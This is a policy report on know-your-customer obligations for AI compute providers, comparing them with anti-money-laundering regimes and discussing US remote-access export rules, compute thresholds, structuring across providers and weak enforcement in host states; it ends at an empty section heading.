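# Know-your-customer obligations for compute providers in states with weak enforcement

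## Customer checks in banking and in computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) laws require a business to identify its customers, verify their identities and understand what they will use the service for. Banks have had these duties for decades under laws against money laundering. Since 2023, researchers and some governments have tried to extend them to compute providers, which give customers access to AI chips, usually by renting them out remotely from a data centre. Banks' checks depend on the state inspecting banks and penalising those that skip the checks, and some states do neither. Because data centres are located in many countries, KYC laws for compute providers would have the same weakness.

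### What compute providers sell, and why governments ask who is buying

Training and running the most advanced AI models takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few developers can afford to build one, so most rent access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider owns the chips and the network, and the customer runs its own software on them remotely. The provider bills by the chip-hour. A company that sells access to a finished model falls outside the definition of a compute provider, because its users never control the hardware.

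The largest sellers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Alibaba and Tencent. Their biggest AI customers are a small group of developers, several of which have close ties to the seller. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic with both Amazon and Google. Meta uses most of its computing power itself, so it is both provider and customer. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such in-house use, because a company could otherwise avoid them by not counting itself as a customer.

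Export control is one reason to identify the customer. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but those controls applied to the physical chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a Chinese company could instead rent chips through the cloud, and that US providers had no obligation to verify who was renting. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule against such remote access through third countries. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applying such a rule requires knowing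 who the customer is and who owns or controls it. For certain chips sold to China itself, a US rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) explicitly requires the recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

Governments also want to know about very large training runs, whoever carries them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual rationale: a training run is detectable because it needs a physical site and a great deal of electricity, a state can withhold chips, and anyone with the usage records can count the operations. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting thresholds for developers and called for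 cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that a common weakness of these arrangements is their reliance on figures that developers report about themselves. A provider that bills for every chip-hour holds a second record of the compute used.

### How the anti-money-laundering system works

US law, chiefly the Bank Secrecy Act as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, makes banks do most of the checking. They must identify their customers, assess the risk they carry, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. When the customer is a company, the bank must also find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. Otherwise a criminal could open an account in the name of a company owned by another company. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone who exercises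 substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Higher-risk customers and countries require enhanced due diligence, which means deeper checks into matters such as where the money came from.

Banks send suspicious activity reports to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that analyses them. Because the unit receives reports from many banks, it can connect transactions that look harmless to each bank alone. Supervisors, by contrast, examine a bank's own procedures and impose penalties when they fall short, whether or not any customer has committed a crime. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, acts as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit at once.

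The government bears a small share of the cost of compliance. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff, while US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022 by one estimate, nearly 180 times as much. The state contributes mainly by penalising firms that neglect their obligations, and the early years of the Bank Secrecy Act show how much compliance depends on this. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low. Then a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, along with more evasive behaviour by customers.

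Because money crosses borders, states also review one another's rules through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989. The FATF sets international standards in 40 recommendations, which become binding only when a state writes them into its own law. Assessors from other states then review the state's work in a mutual evaluation, and a bad result can put the state on one of two public lists. The harsher list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF calls for enhanced due diligence towards Myanmar and for countermeasures against the other two. The "grey list" names states that have serious deficiencies and have promised to correct them under increased monitoring. The FATF (2026) does not call for enhanced due diligence towards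 these states, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers.

The Egmont Group, which had 166 members in 2023, connects financial intelligence units, so a report from a bank in one country can help an investigator in another.

### The proposal to copy it

Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI when Egan and Heim published their paper in October 2023, but later authors cite Egan and Heim's more detailed proposal. They proposed that the US government set a threshold in total computing operations, at about the level used to train the largest models of the day. Providers would verify customers above the threshold and their beneficial owners, keep records, and report any customer that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. The United States would then bring in partner countries and, in the longer term, help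 set up an intergovernmental body like the FATF. Egan and Heim expected a light burden, because only a few customers of a few providers would reach the threshold and because providers already count chip-hours for billing, without looking at customers' code or data. They preferred this scheme to a ban on Chinese use of American clouds because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, which is impossible once a chip has been exported.

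The idea still has supporters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it "a natural extension of its success in finance", but gives little attention to the thirteen years in which the American duty had little effect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a more modest version, in which providers would report each customer's total operations to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year.

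Critics have raised two objections to cloud KYC. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the view of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that it is incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays an argument that highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a small number of cloud companies partly obsolete. The second objection is stronger against controls on the use of finished models than against the original proposal. Running a downloaded model takes far less hardware than training a leading one, and Egan and Heim set their threshold at the scale of training and did not address use.

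### What weak enforcement means

Enforcement is weak where a firm can ignore a duty with little risk that the state will notice and punish the violation. Enforcement can be weak for different reasons, which require different remedies.

Enforcement capacity, a state's practical ability to detect and punish violations, suffers when agencies lack staff and skill or when the law itself has gaps. The FATF's grey list of 19 June 2026 covered 22 jurisdictions and set out what each still had to do. South Sudan had yet to bring a fully functioning financial intelligence unit into operation, and Venezuela needed to give its unit more resources. In Vietnam and Papua New Guinea, the FATF found deficiencies in the offence of money laundering and in the rules on reporting suspicious transactions, which more inspectors would do little to fix.

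Some states could enforce a rule but lack the will to do so. The signs of this are indirect. All of Vietnam's deadlines expired in May 2025, and in October 2026 the FATF put the country on notice over its slow reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. The FATF also asked South Sudan to show stronger political commitment, though South Sudan plainly lacks institutions too. Outsiders often struggle to tell lack of will from lack of capacity, since a government that dislikes a rule can understaff the agency in charge of it. The term "permissive jurisdiction" means a state in which a duty is absent or goes unenforced, whether from lack of capacity or by choice.

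A state's wealth does not reliably predict how well it enforces these rules. The United States was rich during the years when it left the Bank Secrecy Act unenforced. The June list included Monaco, one of the richest places in the world per head, as well as Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands. Monaco's reforms included completing a resourcing programme for its intelligence unit and giving more resources to its investigating judges and prosecutors, so a very wealthy state had had the kind of shortages one expects in a poor one. The British Virgin Islands, a centre for registering companies with owners abroad, still had to ensure that its authorities could get accurate information on those owners. Namibia, far poorer than any of them, left the list that same month after strengthening its supervisors and its intelligence unit. On 30 October the FATF removed both Monaco and the Democratic Republic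 of the Congo, Newsroom America reported, while the British Virgin Islands stayed on the list.

The size of the regulated business relative to its regulator, and how much the state earns from that business, are probably a better guide to weak enforcement than national income. If so, a small, rich state that attracts large data centres deserves as much attention as a poor state with none.

The available measures of capacity come from finance, and each leaves something out:

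- Mutual evaluations are the most thorough. They rate technical compliance (whether the required laws and powers exist) separately from effectiveness (whether they achieve results). But they age, and consequences arrive late: Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the grey list 18 months after the adoption of its report, Kuwait 20 months after.
- The grey list is easier to use and much coarser. It omits states that no assessor has yet reviewed, and some of its entries are old. Syria and Yemen remain on it although both completed their action plans, because the security situation has prevented the visit that would confirm the reforms.
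- Budgets and staff numbers are simple to compare. They reveal nothing about whether the staff understand what they inspect, or whether anyone lets them act on it.
- Counts of investigations, prosecutions and penalties come closer to actual enforcement, and the FATF asks many listed states to show an increase. A low count, though, can mean little crime or little searching.

A good score on any of these may be a poor guide to a state's capacity to supervise computing. A state can have an excellent bank supervisor but nobody who can read a data centre's usage logs. Egan and Heim observed that the AI sector had no established bodies for policing access to cloud computing. In April 2026 Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking reported training compute, so by that standard even the strongest states start with weak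 capacity.

### Where computing differs from banking

Banks serve millions of customers and file so many reports that the few important cases are hard to find. A scheme for training-scale compute would cover very few customers. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $50 million to train, and Egan and Heim note that a customer normally negotiates an order of that size with a sales team. They expect most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it, with few close to it. A regulator with a handful of competent staff could monitor such a market, which is an advantage for small states. But the same concentration also makes providers harder to supervise, because each one is large, knows much more than the regulator about its own systems, and may have a financial interest in the customer it is supposed to check.

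Few companies can make advanced chips, and the United States can influence where they go. This gives governments a means of enforcement that bank supervisors lack. Egan and Heim suggest that the threat of withholding chip exports could ultimately enforce the scheme on foreign companies and states. The threat works best before delivery, since a state that already has its chips has less to lose, and Ansari warns that chip manufacturing will not stay this concentrated for long.

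In banking, a state with strict customer checks can apply them to payments from a lax state through correspondent banks. A small bank that cannot make payments abroad directly holds an account with a larger bank that can, and the larger bank passes the payments on. Banks in the strict state can therefore question or refuse payments that arrive from the lax one. Computing has no such intermediary, because a customer connects directly to the data centre and no second provider in a stricter country has to approve the job before it runs. If the state where the data centre is located does not enforce the duty, no later check will catch what was missed. The closest equivalent to a correspondent bank is a company that rents chips in bulk and sublets them, but such resellers tend to hide the final user from the provider.

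The last difference is that states broadly agree on what money laundering is but have no comparable agreement about what checks on computing should find. The FATF also presses states with defective money-laundering laws to fix them. Training a very large model is lawful almost everywhere. Supplying a company with a Chinese parent may require an American licence even if it breaks no law of the country where the chips are located. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell large-scale training from other work and measure how much computing it used, but this does not distinguish a permitted project from a forbidden one. Egan and Heim list a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need as a warning sign, but an ambitious developer could make the same request legally. A bank clerk who files a report suspects a crime that the authorities in most other countries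 would recognise. A provider's report might concern an offence in one state, a licensing question in another and ordinary business in a third, which would have little reason to spend its inspectors' time on it.

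## What the provider does to identify, count and report

Like a bank, a compute provider has a customer's documents and payment records. Because the customer works on the provider's machines, the provider can also measure how much computing the customer uses. The provider's own measurements are more reliable than identity documents, which the customer supplies. Heim and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed providers to find out which data providers already collect and what a customer could falsify or disguise. The table summarizes their findings from early 2024.

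| Data | Does the provider already hold it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips ordered, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Usually, for maintenance | To some extent, at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | At some providers | To some extent, at a cost in efficiency |
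| The customer's code and data | No, by design | Unclear |

A provider can therefore know almost exactly how much computing it sold and still be wrong about who bought it.

### Finding out who the customer is

Egan and Heim adapted their procedure from banking. Under it, a company that places a large enough order gives its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and lists its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, the provider records full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. Providers already hold some of this information. The privacy policies that Heim and colleagues studied cover names, identity documents, bank details and tax numbers. Beneficial ownership is not among the items they list, so it would probably be the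 main addition. Egan and Heim expect little trouble in getting it, because such a customer will have it ready for its bank. That is a fair assumption about a company that banks in New York or Frankfurt, but a company that banks in a permissive jurisdiction may never have had to provide it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to find out whether anyone in China or the other listed states owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. A subsidiary registered in Singapore counts as Chinese under the rule if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The provider therefore has to trace the chain of shareholders to the top, often through several countries' records.

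The provider then checks the customer's statements against government registries. This check is only as reliable as the registry. Some states register companies without recording who owns them, and others have an ownership register that few companies fill in. A registry that accepts whatever a company files can do more harm than an empty one, because the provider finds a match and stops checking. If the registered owner is a nominee, someone paid to lend their name, the provider has confirmed a false statement. Rich states also have gaps in their ownership records. The United States opened an ownership register in January 2024 to deal with shell companies, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the country from reporting to it.

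Documents are a poor substitute for a registry because they can be forged. Heim and colleagues cite a report on websites that claim to use neural networks to produce convincing images of fake identity cards, and warn that the same method could produce false business papers. For a customer who may be hiding something, they suggest the enhanced due diligence that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the company and its owners. The provider can also ask where the money comes from. Egan and Heim would treat unclear funding as a warning sign, and a customer who could not explain it might lose access. These inquiries are practical for a few dozen very large customers but not for thousands of small ones, which is one reason to keep the threshold high.

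### Following the chips after the sale

The provider also asks what the customer wants the computing for, because it normally has no access to the customer's code or data. It can then compare the answer with the order. Training a large model takes thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, whereas a company that serves a finished model to users can spread the work over many smaller groups of chips. If a customer claims to run a chatbot but insists on one tightly connected cluster of 20,000 chips, the provider has reason to ask why.

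Resellers make all of this harder, because the provider knows the reseller's name, bank account and chip-hours but may know nothing about the final user. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate sub-lessees "where relevant". The US Commerce Department went further in January 2024, proposing a rule that would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to run their own customer identification programmes. The 2026 export rule covers indirect as well as direct access to computing power, so going through a reseller does not remove the licence requirement. In practice, the provider has to require the reseller by contract to pass on its customers' details, and it then depends on checks it did not carry out. A provider that supplies several resellers may also fail to notice that the same final user is buying through more than one of them.

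Once the chips are running, the provider monitors use at a high level. Egan and Heim suggest looking for purchases that outgrow the stated project and patterns of use that do not fit the stated purpose. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 submission to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan explain that a cluster training a model exchanges little data with the outside world, and its internal traffic shows regular bursts when the chips share their updates. A cluster that serves users sends a steady flow of data to many different addresses, with dips at night when demand falls.

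Automated classifiers can detect such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite work on a public data set of more than 3,000 workloads in which a classifier distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that this result carries over to commercial data centres, because researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if every mistake meant reporting an innocent customer's name to a regulator. They therefore suggest using the classifier to check what the customer has declared and having a member of staff follow up when the result is uncertain.

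A customer can disguise a training run, for example by using unusual number formats, leaving chips partly idle or adding false network traffic. Most of these tricks waste computing power, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, but a state-backed customer may be willing to pay for it.

### Reports and records

A customer's compute use would trigger some reports automatically. Heim and Egan suggest that the provider's system issue warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

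Other reports depend on who the customer is, and are closer to a bank's suspicious activity report. The "high-risk" profile that Egan and Heim sketch includes companies on American sanctions and export lists, companies from countries on the FATF's harsher list, and companies whose owners, directors or board members have strong ties to a "country of concern". It also includes connections from IP addresses in such a country and large flows of data to or from it. Data flows are a more reliable sign than IP addresses, because the provider can measure how much data leaves a cluster, while a customer can disguise an IP address with cheap software. Several of the criteria depend on American foreign policy, and a regulator elsewhere might not accept nationality or a university post as grounds for suspicion. Broad criteria also encourage providers to report too much.

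The provider keeps records of the large orders it has accepted and refused. Providers already keep customer data for as long as their business or the law requires, so without a legal minimum the retention period is a commercial decision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect these identity records together with usage logs and system configurations. Records matter more where enforcement is weak, because a file that nobody reads this year can still support an investigation after a change of government or a leak. Records of refusals can also help other providers turn away a rejected customer who tries again with the same papers, but only if those providers learn of them.

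### Installed power and accumulated operations

Every scheme needs to define a large customer. It can measure size by the computing power of the chips available to the customer at a given moment, or by the total computation those chips have done over time.

US export rules measure installed power in total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, the formula is:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

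The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to represent each number. Including it lets regulators compare chips that do many rough calculations with chips that do fewer precise ones. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

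The second measure is an accumulated total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the standard calculation, which it takes from Heim and colleagues:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that one chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills and the peak speed from the manufacturer, but it has to measure or assume the utilisation. Multiplying these four figures gives an upper limit on the computing used for any single project, because the customer may have divided the chips among several. Egan and Heim note that development as a whole can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run.

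An example shows how far apart the two measures are. The American rule on remote access applies above 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. Divided by 15,824, that comes to about 758 H100 chips. Each performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak, so at 40 percent utilisation the cluster performs:

758 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

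The revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The cluster would need nearly ten and a half years to reach that threshold. This is consistent with Heim and Egan's estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at the same utilisation, or 63 times as many chips for about one sixty-third of the time.

The two thresholds therefore catch different customers. A Chinese-owned company that rents 800 H100s for a year passes 12,000,000 TPP on the first day, but performs only about 10<sup>25</sup> operations over the year, a tenth of the American reporting figure. A customer who rents 50,000 chips for a single day is far above the TPP limit but uses less than 2 percent of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A customer with a cluster below 12,000,000 TPP would need more than a decade to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The Executive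 Order also had a limit for installed computing power, set at more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 2026 limit is some 130 times lower because it is meant to restrict particular companies' access to chips, whereas the order was meant to reveal where the largest models could be trained.

A regulator with few resources can check installed computing power more easily than accumulated operations. An inspector can compare a contract with the number of chips in a data hall before the customer has computed anything. Measuring accumulated operations requires months of logs and an agreed figure for utilisation. However, accumulated operations are closer to what most AI rules are about, since a large cluster that stands idle or renders films trains no model.

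### Structuring

A developer can avoid a reporting threshold for computing by opening several accounts at one provider, dividing the work among several providers at once, or moving from one provider to the next before its usage there reaches the threshold. Some bank customers used a similar method when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, splitting their money into smaller sums across several days or accounts. This practice is known as structuring, and the United States later made it a crime.

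Several accounts at one provider are the easiest case, because the provider can see all the accounts and much of the traffic between them. Egan and Heim expect that most providers already look for customers who pose as several to get round their terms of service. But if each account belongs to a different shell company, the provider has to recognise the common owner, which is hard where registries are unreliable.

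When a customer rents from several providers, no single provider knows how much it rents in total. Suppose a Chinese-owned developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. Each cluster has about 11,000,000 TPP, which is below the American limit, and clusters are counted together only if they are in one data centre or in "linked" data centres that operate as a unified whole. Together the 3,500 chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in under three months if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency.

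That condition used to make the plan unrealistic, because chips training one model had to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods need far less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies merge their results only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by groups of chips that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice regular exchanges with the same outside addresses, but a developer could lengthen or vary the intervals to hide them. The paper concludes that such methods make parallel structuring "significantly more feasible than before", but describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models across continents with up to 10 billion parameters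 (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small compared with the leading models.

Heim and colleagues argue that there is a natural limit to how far a developer can avoid the threshold by splitting work among providers. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times the computing of the last, so if the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer who wants to build the next one unnoticed has to divide the work among more than ten providers, and few companies can supply a share that large. The argument is convincing for developers at the frontier. It is weaker for a developer who wants only a model of twice the threshold, because three providers are enough, and for a scheme with a low threshold, because many more companies can supply each share.

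A customer that moves from provider to provider can stay below a threshold based on total computing, because the count restarts at zero with each new contract. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that uses a cluster large enough to reach the threshold within a few months deserves attention even if it leaves after three weeks.

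All the other remedies involve sharing information. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare their lists of near-threshold customers by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. A provider would learn that one of its large customers also rents heavily elsewhere, without seeing its competitors' other clients. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the antitrust authorities for guidance and point out that these authorities have already approved sharing information on cyber threats. One-way reports to the government would raise fewer antitrust concerns. But the twice-yearly reports proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would often come too late, since a 60-day training run could begin and end between two of them.

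Matching also needs a common identifier. If the developer rents from five providers through five different shell companies, a cryptographic comparison of company names will find no match. Comparing the identity numbers of beneficial owners would work better, provided that each provider found the true owner, but one provider in a state with a useless registry is enough to hide a fifth of the project.

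*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also points out that detecting structured training depends on each provider recognising training when it happens, and that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise it as other work. This is a serious problem for a rule that counts only training. Counting every chip-hour, whatever its use, avoids the problem but also includes many companies that only serve popular models to their users.

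Investigators can also trace spending. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million under the restrictions of one proposed international agreement. At 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the cost rises to several billion dollars. Spending this large shows up in bank accounts and purchase orders, which an authority could audit. This work would fall to a financial intelligence unit, and the states with the least reliable providers may not have a working one.

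### Computing that the duty does not reach

A developer that owns its chips has no provider to check it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even if the rules cover in-house computing, the check loses its independence when the developer and the provider are one company or close partners. Both want the project to succeed, which gives them a reason to report falsely. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, stricter conditions for operating licences and direct inspections. All of these need a capable regulator, whereas the KYC duty was attractive partly because it let private companies do most of the checking.

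Physical measurements might partly make up for a provider that does not report. Each training step runs a model forward to produce an output, then backward to adjust its parameters, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. This cycle repeats thousands of times and creates a rhythm in the data centre's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this rhythm in a whole facility's power supply without relying on the operator's reports. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that an operator had declared as inference (the use of a finished model), with false alarms in 1 percent of cases, provided the operator made no other attempt to hide the training.

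They then tested eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. It concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, it also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model this way. If the results hold in real data centres, a power meter could suit a small regulator well, because it is cheap and requires little cooperation. It shows that someone is training a model but not who, so the identity check is still needed alongside it.

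Encryption also limits what a provider can see. Many recent chips offer confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the customer's code and data encrypted even from the owner of the machine. The provider can still measure a project's size by counting chips and hours, but it cannot see the content. Executive Order 14110, for instance, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a provider could not tell whether a customer's encrypted data were of that kind. The same technology could in principle let customers prove selected facts about a project, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024 but not yet proven in commercial use.

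Training thresholds also miss the capability a model gains from extra computing when it is used. *Beyond Training* points out that the main thresholds in the EU and the United States ignored this computing. A capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem. A provider that records all chip-hours would notice such heavy use, but it could not easily tell a dangerous project from a busy customer-service system.

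### Who should receive the reports

Banks report to the financial intelligence unit of the country where they operate. The direct equivalent for compute providers is an authority in the host state, where the data centre stands. The authority's inspectors can enter the building, the state's courts can order the operator to hand over evidence, and a report that stays in the country raises fewer conflicts between legal systems.

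The report's effect then depends on that authority. If the authority ignores it, the provider has still met its obligation, but no action follows. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to offer light oversight to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Such a government has little reason to read reports about its providers' best customers. If an official leaks the report, the customer learns of the suspicion and can move its work elsewhere.

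Abuse of the duty is worse than neglect, because it harms people the duty was never meant to catch. A full file contains the home addresses, nationalities and birth dates of a company's owners and directors. A repressive government could use it to help locate an exiled opponent who runs a software company or sits on its board. A high threshold limits this danger, since few dissidents rent tens of thousands of chips. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would have required American providers to verify all their foreign customers, including the smallest. A similar law in a repressive state would expose many more people.

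Usage data is commercially sensitive because the size of a cluster and the date work begins would show competitors when a company is training its next model and roughly how large it will be. A host government that owns or favours a rival developer could pass this information on. Heim and colleagues believe the commercial and strategic value of advanced AI gives states, not only authoritarian ones, strong incentives to misuse any access they obtain. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges companies to assist the intelligence services on request, and American orders that required Microsoft to give the government access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022.

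If providers report to their home state, the system doesn't have to rely on a weak or hostile host state. Since a few companies run data centres in many countries, one competent authority could receive reports covering a large part of the world market. It could penalise the parent company and order it to cut off a customer remotely, without help from the local police. But it could not send inspectors into the data centre, and it would be collecting information on people and companies in other countries, whose governments might object.

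Privacy law gives them grounds to do so. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and a legal obligation counts only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American duty to report a German customer does not qualify by itself. The European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges to any American reporting duty that covers foreign customers. Monitoring the use of finished models would be even harder to justify because, as *Beyond Training* notes, records of individual queries intrude on users far more than a record of the total compute used in a training run.

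To reduce these conflicts between allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the government of the country where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information with the United States. For example, a German company's details would go to the German government first. This suits countries that trust each other, but it doesn't help when the customer's own government is behind the project.

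A joint body of several states could add up one customer's use across providers and borders, which no single recipient can do, so it would be the best place to detect structuring. But its members would have to agree on what to look for, and a leak in any member state could expose every member's files. To reduce that risk, the body could hold less data. Providers could submit encrypted identifiers and usage totals, and the body would ask for a name only when the combined figure crossed the threshold. Heim and colleagues favour similar restraint at national level, with providers reporting only on reasonable suspicion and keeping detailed records confidential until an investigation requires them.

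For a multinational provider in a state with weak enforcement, the home state is probably the most useful recipient of reports today, and a joint body could be added later. The host authority could receive proof that the checks took place and a figure for the total computing sold, but not customers' personal details. A locally owned provider is a harder case because its home state and host state are the same. If that state ignores or abuses the reports, no other government can use authority over the provider's headquarters to demand its records. It would need another route, such as conditions attached to the chips the provider imported.

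## How one state's rules reach data centres in another

The chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor remain subject to American export law after they are sold, although the United States has no ordinary authority over the data centre itself. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has used its authority over chips to require a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world serves companies from China or certain other states on a large scale.

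### A law that follows the chip

The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, cover American goods anywhere in the world and many foreign-made goods. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but the "foreign direct product rule" extends US law to chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. A foreign product is normally exempt if American components make up only a small part of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule removes this exemption where someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. A server assembled in Thailand can therefore stay under US control because of the chips in it.

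The regulations apply when goods leave the United States, when they move from one foreign country to another, and when their user or use changes within a foreign country. Lawyers call this last case an in-country transfer. In cloud computing, a chip can be transferred this way without leaving its rack. If a data centre in Johor has served only Malaysian companies and starts renting its chips to a company from Shenzhen, the use of the chips has changed, and the United States can require a licence for the change.

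For years BIS did not apply this reasoning to the cloud. It advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. Chinese companies could therefore rent the chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the new rule narrows the old position considerably without overturning it. BIS still does not define remote access as an export. It controls the delivery of chips to the data centre and any later change in their use, and whether either needs a licence depends on who the data centre's customers are.

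### Earlier attempts

The Commerce Department first tried to regulate the cloud companies themselves. In January 2024 it proposed requiring them to identify their customers, relying on a 2021 executive order on malicious hacking and on Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the department had issued a final version. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department still had a legal basis for reviving the proposal.

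The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025, set limits on chip exports by country. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes three tiers, with close allies at the top and states such as China, which would normally have been refused chips, at the bottom. Each middle-tier country would have had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could have doubled its country's quota by giving the United States certain assurances, so the rule would have rewarded host states for cooperating. The November rule hardly does this. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

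In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a legal route for selling Nvidia's H200 chip, and others of similar or lower performance, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to run know-your-customer checks and limit what it rents out. The exporter must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. The United States thus relies on Chinese data centres to check their own customers, in a state that has little reason to help American inspectors.

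The January rule also treats the same company differently depending on where it wants the chips. BIS considers an application to ship H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai on its merits, but normally refuses one to ship them to its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. Before November, the subsidiary could rent chips instead.

Congress could put these controls in a statute, which would be harder to undo than a regulation, as the short life of the Diffusion Rule suggests. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access without linking it to the transfer of a chip. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was also weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

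### What the November rule requires

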